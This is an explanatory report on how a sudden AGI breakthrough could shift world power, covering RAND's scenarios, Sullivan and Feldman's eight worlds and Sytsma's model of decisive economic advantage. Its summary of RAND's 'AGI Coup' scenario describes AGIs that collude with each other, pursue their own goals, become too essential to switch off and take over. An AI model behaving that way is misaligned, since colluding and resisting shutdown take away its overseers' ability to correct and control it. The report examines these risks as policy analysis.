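# What a sudden AGI breakthrough could do to world power: dominance for one actor or instability for all

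## What an AGI breakthrough is and why its effects are disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do, but researchers disagree about the exact threshold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets it at the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets it higher, requiring AGI to at least match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd of RAND, an American policy research institute, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". If they are right, governments may have to react to a breakthrough without being able to agree that it has happened.

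Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Some analysts think the first country or company to build such systems could dominate all the others. Others expect rivals to catch up, or to attack before they fall too far behind. Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: how large a lead would be, how long it would last, and whether its owner could use it to gain power over others. For example, a country may have a very large lead for only a few weeks, or keep a lead long enough to grow rich but still be unable to control its neighbours.

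A breakthrough counts as sudden when capability jumps within months, rather than through steady progress in which competitors can see each advance and follow it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the debate's vocabulary, called a takeoff "fast" if it took minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it took months or years, as Thorstad (2024) recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. A jump within months is therefore at the fast end of Bostrom's moderate range, but it is still very fast for a government. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

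### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could then design an even better one.

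MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for taking this seriously on growth rates. In the trends they gathered in early 2025, running a model of fixed ability became about ten times cheaper each year, while the stock of chips available for running models grew about 2.5 times. Together, these trends mean that the number of AI workers the world can run grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at something like the AI rate, and a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

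That much requires only that current trends continue. An explosion would add a software feedback loop, in which AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI, and so on without any new chips. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles performance but the second improves it only by a factor of 1.5, the burst of progress fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance of an accelerating loop.

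Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis are far too generous. The hypothesis holds that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and finds several reasons to expect the opposite. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, only by adding enormous amounts of labour and capital. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chips need mines, factories and electricity, and the size of atoms limits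 how small their components can be. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. To warn about extrapolation, Thorstad cites a well-known 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026.

The argument from chess ratings is the weakest of these. Ord points out that the Elo scale is a logarithm of playing strength, so a linear rise in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential can therefore depend on the scale used to measure it. The points about ideas and bottlenecks are harder to answer, but they apply mainly to growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, and Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Even if Thorstad is right, the balance of power could shift with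 much less than a singularity, for example if one country's AI became ten times as capable and then stopped improving.

A common model of an intelligence explosion is the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is AI capability, k is a constant and r sets how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. With r equal to 1, growth is exponential. With r above 1, capability reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord objects that real AI improves in rounds, each of which takes some "generation time". If no round can take less than, say, a week, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date, however much each round adds. Capability can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would fit because they add up to one year, but rounds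 of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not, because their sum grows without limit.

Some cycles of AI development, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model, take seconds. Others take months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortens the time each cycle takes, settle into a fast but steady exponential once that time can fall no further, and flatten as capability nears some ceiling. Ord also shows that nobody can tell from a finite stretch of results whether a process will explode, so a government that closely watched a rival's progress for a year would still not know whether that progress was going to explode.

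### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now does a large share of the work of building AI, though people still direct it. In September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published figures on its own research and development. Claude "led" about 26 percent of that work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, as Yang reports in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*. "Led" means that Claude did most of the job while a person gave high-level instructions and supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, were doing research and engineering inside the company at the same time. The laboratories have no common way of measuring this, Hu (2026) notes in *AI正自主制造下一代AI？*, so outsiders cannot use such figures to tell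 which company is ahead.

Expected dates for AGI have moved much closer since 2023. Rendall and colleagues write that many people now expect it within a decade and that a few think it is already here. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that many leaders of the top laboratories believe even superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with scale, though other researchers are more sceptical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The median respondent also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion about as likely to be right as wrong, an answer that had hardly changed since 2016.

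### From a lead to domination

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the greatest possible prize, "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". The term describes an ability, and whoever has it might be too cautious or too decent to use it, or might try and fail.

Such an advantage is easiest to imagine if change is very fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted this in the online discussion of Bostrom's book under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional if change came more slowly. His doubt was partly about scale. A project with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At ten thousand times, it would account for a modest fraction of world output.

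In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, argued that even gradual progress could let one actor dominate. He thought that in the industrial era, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered them. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would give the same advantage. Technology companies often have leads of that length. A company that kept its discoveries secret might keep its lead, because spies would have only a few years to steal from a single firm, whereas industrial spies had decades and a whole economy to steal from.

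Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, like the lead in ideas, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The lead in time holds steady only if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If the leader makes a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, its lead in time shrinks. A stock of secrets equal to three years of progress at the old pace amounts to less than four months once everybody works ten times faster. Kokotajlo still believes that a short lead would be enough and that short leads are common, but no longer expects the lead to last, except for a company that did something like 30 percent of the strategically relevant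 research when the takeoff began.

The correction brings Kokotajlo's view close to that of people who think diffusion erodes every technological lead. Diffusion is the spread of a technology by copying, trade, theft or independent discovery. The usual example is the atomic bomb, which gave the United States a first-mover advantage, a temporary lead from getting there first. That lead lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 with the help of spies. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make an AGI lead just as brief. Segal describes a related hope among middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union that using AI throughout their economies will matter as much as inventing it.

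Segal warns that followers might never catch up if advanced models rapidly improve themselves, and Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Kokotajlo conceded that domination might depend on the gap in ideas rather than the gap in time. Advances can therefore keep spreading to rivals but reach them too late to prevent domination. If growth then flattens, as Ord expects, the follower has a chance to close the gap, unless the leader has already done something irreversible or gained what RAND researchers call a decisive economic advantage, a lead that keeps widening through economic feedback.

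### Why others would want to stop the winner

Rivals would have to live through that interval, and they can see it coming. Their likely reaction starts with the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and arm as well, and nobody ends up safer. For example, one country builds a missile shield purely for defence, and a neighbour that fears its own missiles have become useless builds more of them.

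Nuclear weapons have limited this dilemma because the major powers have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an enemy's first attack. A submarine hidden in the ocean can fire back even if every city and air base at home is destroyed, so a surprise attack gains nothing. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find the submarines, while others expect countermeasures to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear alone, even if groundless, could make states quick to strike in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles, so a worried government may assume the worst.

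A government that does assume the worst has a motive for preventive attack, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be much weaker later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 for this reason, to keep Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AGI could create the same incentive, especially if the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use its AGI to dominate the others. Such a promise is hard to believe because the country would soon be strong enough to break it. A leading company has a similar problem at home. Christiano thought an economically dominant AI firm was much more likely to have its assets seized by force than to succeed in seizing everyone else's. The usual argument for racing to AGI is that the winner could dominate the world, but a rival government that believes this has a strong reason to prevent anyone from winning.

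## RAND's eight scenarios and other ways of sorting the outcomes

In July 2025 RAND published *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), which contains eight short stories about the world after AGI, written to help American policymakers prepare. In one, the United States becomes dominant, and in another, China risks a war to prevent that. The report defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can, and assumes that such AI is possible and will transform the world.

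Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND technique for finding the weak points of a plan. The planner lists everything that must hold for the plan to work, then chooses signposts, which are events that would show an assumption is failing. For example, if a plan relies on keeping advanced chips out of China, one signpost could be a Chinese factory making comparable chips in large numbers. They applied the technique to imagined futures, so each scenario comes with the assumptions it depends on.

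Pavel and colleagues began with the academic literature, found little theory in it, and added statements from industry, journalists and technologists. They then tested draft scenarios in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. The drafts sorted the future by whether governments managed to control AGI, but the interviewees kept returning to how many actors would be able to build it. They also disliked a simple choice between America "winning" and "losing". Pavel's team rebuilt the scenarios around both points.

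They chose futures for their impact, including "tail risks", which are improbable but could be very damaging. They did not look for the likeliest futures or try to cover every possibility. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others had published that April, follows the path to superintelligence in much more detail. RAND's set is broader and shallower, with two axes:

| | The United States gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | AGI is halted |
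|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralised:** several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **Centralised:** one actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" scenario, laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. It helps defenders as much as attackers, so the military balance holds. The United States and its allies pull ahead because they adopt AGI faster and jointly keep advanced chips from China and Russia. Pavel and colleagues admit they do not know whether leading in AGI would bring this advantage, since a country that copies quickly might get the same benefits.

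In Cold War 2, AGI is so expensive that only the United States and China can afford it. Each tries to stop the other from getting it, but both fail and end up about equal. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. Both sides deploy autonomous drones, submarines and cyber weapons, and a clash over Taiwan could start by mistake.

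The Corked Bottle scenario begins with an accident, such as an AI failure that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty, similar to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that limits AGI and opens their data centres to monitoring. The United States and China both sign but cheat, because monitoring is patchy and neither trusts the other. The label "halted" is therefore not quite accurate, since development slows but continues.

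The Authoritarian Advantage scenario depends on AGI suiting dictatorships better than democracies. Automated surveillance identifies dissidents, and a truthful AI adviser makes up for subordinates who tell dictators what they want to hear. China exports surveillance systems to Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, while unemployment, disinformation and protectionism weaken the United States. Pavel and colleagues assume in this scenario that AGI will be loyal and honest.

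In The AGI Coup, Pavel and colleagues assume the opposite. A few companies race to build AGI and cut corners on safety. Firms and armies hand over more and more decisions, since those that hesitate fall behind. The AGIs cooperate with each other, pursue their own goals and become too essential to switch off. Pavel and colleagues do not try to explain how the AGIs would take over.

Mushroom Cloud Computing describes a preventive attack. China watches the American lead in AI grow while chip restrictions squeeze its economy, and concludes that waiting will only make it weaker. It threatens Taiwan, the centre of advanced chipmaking, and the conflict could spiral out of control. The scenario is modelled on Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when Japanese leaders preferred war to decline under American sanctions. China's nuclear weapons and deep ties to the world economy might make it more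 cautious than Japan was, but Pavel and colleagues think the fear of permanent inferiority could outweigh that caution.

### How a windfall and a breakdown would unfold

The New '90s scenario is named after the decade following the Cold War, when the United States had no equal. It is RAND's clearest case of a windfall, or extraordinary wealth or power for whoever develops or controls AGI first. In this scenario, American companies build AGI in unusually close partnership with their government. The technology turns out to favour attackers because it is much better at finding security flaws in software than at fixing them. Washington therefore decides not to let it spread and takes direct control of development.

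American chip production and data centres then expand greatly. Rivals fall more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. Export controls may have deprived them of chips, tight security may have stopped them from stealing American models, or they may have found no other technical route. American AGI speeds up research in materials science, biology and manufacturing, which boosts economic growth and strengthens the armed forces. In the end, Washington decides who may use the most advanced AI and how to share the benefits.

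The New '90s scenario assumes that the United States can keep AGI away from hostile countries and that those countries are too weak to resist. The first assumption is open to doubt because, as Pavel and colleagues point out in the coalition scenario, the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone and cannot deny chips to its adversaries without its allies' help. In The New '90s, they simply assume that the country has become far more self-reliant.

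They also leave out how fast AI is improving, and without that nobody can tell how much a one-year lead would matter. If capability doubles every year, the lead might bring wealth and influence, but if it doubles every month, the lead could be a decisive strategic advantage.

In The Wild Frontier, governments lose control of both AGI and the resources needed to build it. Export controls fail, and new manufacturers learn to make advanced chips. Powerful models spread because companies publish them, thieves steal them, or AGI proves cheaper to build than expected. States use AGI against each other, companies rush to automate before their competitors do, and criminals and political radicals also get hold of it.

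Only careful developers put limits on their systems, and many systems do work that is too complicated for people to check. Some malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. Governments also face job losses, cyberattacks and foreign aggression. They might cope with any one of these problems, but they don't have the resources to handle them all at once. The United States and its adversaries both end up weaker than before AGI.

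All of this depends on AGI being cheap and easy to build. Pavel and colleagues compare it to the 1960s, when China's first nuclear test raised fears of a rush of new nuclear powers. That rush never came, partly because the material for a bomb is hard to make. But a trained model is a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough chips can run it. Even if AGI stays very expensive to build, it could become cheap to copy, and one large theft could turn The New '90s into The Wild Frontier.

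### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

The ease of copying is one of three questions in Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman has built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily catch up with a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to imitate. AI that levels off would still be powerful but uneven, for example brilliant at coding and poor at judgment. Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds:

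| World | How far AI goes | Catching up | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the top |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | All-out proliferation |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief period of American dominance |
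| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race with lower stakes |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI systems around the world |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, like the one over 5G mobile networks |

World Two is close to The New '90s, and World Three to The Wild Frontier. The two sets differ mainly in their sorting criteria. RAND's second axis is who gains power, which is what a government wants to find out. Sullivan and Feldman sort by conditions that intelligence agencies could watch for in advance, such as how quickly rivals reproduce a new capability. They also leave open how powerful AI will become, whereas Pavel and colleagues assume that it will transform the world.

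The best policy depends on which world emerges. World One might justify a new Manhattan Project, with military secrecy and the strictest export controls that Washington can enforce. In World Seven, secrecy would achieve little because China could quickly reproduce American advances. The United States might do better to license safe versions of its systems widely, so that other countries build on them rather than Chinese ones.

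The answer to one of the three questions can change the answer to another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence in World Two, China would probably start racing "overnight", turning World Two into World One. They say little about how dangerous that change could be. They warn of accidents and unintended escalation and ask whether a leading United States should block others from superintelligence, but they do not discuss the possibility that China would attack while it still could, as in Mushroom Cloud Computing.

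Their questions cover how large a lead might be and how long it might last, but not whether its owner could turn it into power over others. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, concentrates on that step. It lists five ways in which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political upheaval. A country would gain power only if its AGI could do specific valuable jobs more cost-effectively than the alternatives. A country could therefore have AGI to itself for years and gain much less than its rivals feared.

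### Companies, factions and a plateau

RAND's scenarios and Sullivan and Feldman's worlds mostly describe what happens to states. Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026), in *AI National Security Scenarios*, pay more attention to who is in charge inside the winning country. Their report for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, came out of a workshop with about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. They combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers into 30 possible futures, and described five of them.

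In one version of the Hypercompetition scenario, five companies have superintelligence, two in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere. Governments either leave these companies alone or take orders from them. In Hyperpower, a single actor controls the only superintelligence. That actor could be a chief executive with a few allies, or a faction within a government, and could use it to rule everyone else permanently. Even if the United States gained power this way, the result could be disastrous for most Americans.

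Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that even a well-established democracy could restrain a faction that controlled both superintelligence and the army. They suggest putting such a system under an international body whose member states could threaten each other with retaliation. They also think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence at all, but they include scenarios in which people do because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that.

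Companies could gain a great deal of power with much weaker AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sorts five scenarios, each with two endings, by the speed of progress and how centralised development is. In an ending called "Silicon blackmail", five American firms dominate the market for AI agents. European businesses come to depend on these firms so heavily that the firms can fight regulation by threatening to leave.

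Unlike RAND, the Centre for Future Generations also describes a plateau, in which developers run out of good training data and AI never becomes generally intelligent. One version of the plateau ends well, with people using cheap AI as an ordinary tool. In the other, hackers exploit the failed safeguards of an openly released model to cripple shops, delivery networks and local governments, so serious instability might not require AGI.

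### Why scenarios give no odds

Scenarios can show how an outcome might come about and what would have to be true first, but not how likely it is. RAND's set is especially unsuited to judging likelihood because RAND chose the cases for their impact. Pavel and colleagues asked their interviewees which of the draft futures was most likely, but published only the themes of the answers, without a count.

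Detail can also make a scenario seem likelier than it is, because each added detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. The New '90s requires AGI that does what its makers want, an America that can manage largely without foreign suppliers, effective limits on the spread of AGI, a government that keeps its legitimacy, and rivals too weak to fight back. If each of these had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17 percent.

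In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) criticise the use of fictional scenarios instead of probabilities to predict the effects of AI. Pavel and colleagues state that they are not making predictions, so the criticism applies more to readers who assume the eight scenarios are equally likely.

Good estimates would be hard to get in any case. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI, interviewed senior national security leaders and found that the future of AI is unclear enough to allow "radically different, and often incompatible, visions" of international security. RAND's assumptions changed within two years. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, sorted four futures by who controlled AI: American companies, the American government, China or an international consortium. They thought computing power was too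 widely available for governments to control AI through it. By 2025, control over chips was central to several of RAND's scenarios.

The best argument for such exercises is that leaders often see a danger coming and still fail to plan for it. Chorev and Predd (2025) cite the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. Each upset an American president's strategy, although policymakers could have foreseen many of the forces behind it. Chorev and Predd want Washington to prepare now for AI crises that could arrive this decade, whether or not it expects rapid progress.

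Sullivan and Feldman propose that a government first test each policy against the world it thinks most likely, then check which policies would do damage if that guess were wrong. They also want it to protect itself against the worst worlds, even if those seem improbable. This method needs at least rough probabilities, which they expect the intelligence agencies to keep up to date.

Preparing for one bad outcome can make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes this as a choice between control and distribution. Restricting access to the best models may keep them away from terrorists, but it also concentrates power among those who still have access. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, look for measures that would help whatever course AGI takes. They want the United States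 to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

### Does centralisation decide the outcome?

Pavel and colleagues call centralisation "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development, but their table suggests that it does not separate windfall from instability, since each row contains both. Development by several actors may end in a triumph for the democracies or in chaos, while development led by one actor may end in American dominance or war. The AGI Coup is hard to place because it is in the one-actor row even though several companies build the AGIs.

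Centralisation is a better guide to the kind of danger. More AGIs mean more careless and malicious users, as RAND's interviewees pointed out, while a single clear leader gives everyone else a reason to stop it.

The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing both begin with the United States ahead and export controls holding China back. In The New '90s, China is already too weak to mount a challenge, but in Mushroom Cloud Computing it can still strike and believes its decline will be permanent. China might attack even if it has misjudged what AGI can do.

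Mushroom Cloud Computing and The New '90s could be two moments in the same history. Before reaching The New '90s, the United States might have to pass through a period when China can see what is coming and still has time to act. RAND's table doesn't show timing. CNAS divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, only one has it, or both have it. Mushroom Cloud Computing belongs to the second phase and The New '90s to the third.

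The Centre for Future Generations tells a single story of an arms race that can end in war or in a truce. By mid-2028 the United States is close to superhuman AI and has refused China's demand for a pause in military AI. In the ending called "Hot war", Chinese troops land on Taiwan, automated command systems retaliate within seconds, and the two countries strike each other's data centres. In "Multipolar world", China blockades the island instead. After a nuclear standoff, both sides agree to pause some military AI programmes, and outside inspectors monitor the truce. Both endings start with the same number of AI developers and the same American lead, but a blockade leaves time to bargain.

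## An economic model of when an early lead becomes permanent

Scenarios such as The New '90s assume that the country with the first AGI would keep pulling ahead. Most leads in earlier technologies, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors, shrank as other countries copied the technology. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, uses a mathematical model to work out when AGI would break that pattern. It treats AGI as AI that can replace human workers in every economically valuable task.

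Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time to matter. The definition sets no minimum size, so a country 30 percent richer than its rival has such an advantage if feedback keeps widening the gap this way, while one five times richer does not if the gap is closing. The definition also leaves out power over others, so the model covers how long a lead lasts, but not what the leader could do with it.

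### The gaps and what moves them

The model compares two economies, a leader and a follower, on four measures. Each economy can be a single country or a bloc. Technology (x) is how much each worker, human or AI, can produce. Deployment (z) is how much AI labour the economy has put to work. Hardware (h) is the chips, data centres and electricity that run AI, and capital (κ) is ordinary machines and buildings per person. The symbol Δ is the leader's value minus the follower's. All the values are logarithms, so each gap represents a ratio. A gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and a gap of 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

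The gap in income per person, Δy, follows from the others:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose better technology and wider deployment make the leader twice as productive. With its old stock of capital, it is about 1.6 times as rich. Higher productivity then attracts investment, and once capital has caught up, the leader is twice as rich. In the fast version of the model, capital catches up immediately, while in the slow version it takes roughly ten years to get halfway.

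Three equations give the yearly change in the other gaps:

d(Δx)/dt = φ + λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh)

d(Δz)/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

d(Δh)/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

Each of λx, λz and λh is a single symbol. The table explains them all, with the range of values that Sytsma tried.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
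| λx | The effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning by doing: how much wider deployment improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much an income gap adds to the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 |
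| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The most important of these is λx. If it is negative, the follower copies faster than the leader pulls ahead, so the technology gap shrinks. At −0.14, it halves in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap widens by itself because better AI helps the leader build still better AI, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

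The "min" and "max" terms account for hardware shortages. A leader learns only from AI that it runs, so learning depends on the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. When the leader wants to deploy more than its hardware allows, the τ term pulls deployment back, and otherwise that term is zero.

Some of these ranges have much better support than others. Capital's share of income is well measured. The range for λz is based on the spread of smartphones, and the range for λh on the time needed to build chip factories and data centres. The low end of μ corresponds to investing 0.3 percent of national income in AI hardware, close to the world's recent spending on cloud computing, and the high end to a wartime effort of 10 percent. There is no historical evidence for β and ρ, so Sytsma lets them range from no effect to a very strong one.

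### Two ways to pull ahead without an intelligence explosion

Once the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero, and the lead survives only if the gaps sustain each other. Suppose hardware is plentiful and λx and λz are both negative, so neither gap could last by itself. Each year, a deployment gap adds βΔz to the technology gap, while copying removes a fraction |λx| of the technology gap, so the technology gap settles at β/|λx| times the deployment gap. Similarly, a technology gap supports a deployment gap ρ/|λz| times its size.

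One trip round this loop multiplies the original gap by βρ/(λxλz). If the result is greater than 1, the gap comes back larger than it started and keeps growing. The condition for divergence is therefore:

βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. For example, a country that uses AI in all its hospitals and factories gains experience that improves the AI, and the improved AI has still more uses. The leader can pull away even though its rival is constantly copying its technology.

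When hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy only as much AI as it has hardware to run, so Δh takes the place of Δz. With fast capital the income gap becomes Δx + Δh, and the hardware equation turns into:

d(Δh)/dt = μΔx + (λh + μ)Δh

Reinvested income now offsets part of the hardware gap's natural decline. If λh + μ is still negative, the loop runs from technology to income to hardware and back to technology, and the gap grows when:

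βμ > λx(λh + μ)

A chip shortage slows the leader down, but if the leader spends its extra income on hardware and learns from running it, the shortage also leaves the poorer country unable to afford to catch up. Slow capital delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. It doesn't affect whether the lead grows when hardware is plentiful, and the same inequality is still enough to make the lead grow when hardware is scarce.

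Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with sample economies called archetypes. The table tests three of them against both conditions.

| Archetype | λx, λz and λh | β, ρ, μ | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 |
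| Development flywheel | −0.2 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 |

In the "scaling wall" scenario, AI progress stalls, the follower copies the leader quickly, and the leader learns little from deployment. The lead shrinks whether or not there are enough chips.

In the stable gap, the outcome depends on hardware. With unlimited chips, the lead would grow, because 0.08 is well above 0.0225. But growing deployment soon uses up the available hardware, and the second condition then fails. Solving the equations for that case shows the gap shrinking by only about 2 percent a year, which would leave roughly two-thirds of it after 20 years. A lead can therefore last for decades without being a decisive economic advantage.

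The development flywheel diverges whether hardware is plentiful or scarce, but the gap doubles in about a year with plentiful hardware and in about four and a half years with scarce hardware. A fourth archetype, the intelligence explosion, needs neither condition because its λx is 0.1, and any positive λx makes the model diverge.

At the midpoints of the parameter ranges, whether the lead lasts depends on hardware. With β and ρ at 0.5 and the λ terms halfway along their negative ranges, βρ is 0.25 and λxλz is only 0.034, so the flywheel condition holds easily. With scarce hardware, the two sides of the condition are about 0.026 and 0.028, and the gap slowly closes.

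### What 4,000 simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading. At the top of the range, a 24-month head start would make the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's.

In every group, 20 to 24 percent of runs converged, meaning that the lead eventually disappeared. The next table gives the share of runs in which the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

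| Head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

If the two started out equal, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to get there. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire annual output each year.

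A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changed the share of runs that converged. The feedback determines whether a lead lasts, and the head start mainly affects how soon it becomes enormous. Many leads also grew very slowly. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A decisive economic advantage could therefore exist for two decades without producing unusual income figures.

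Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting in hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone, because a growing flywheel usually runs short of chips and turns into the hardware loop. Sytsma's shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

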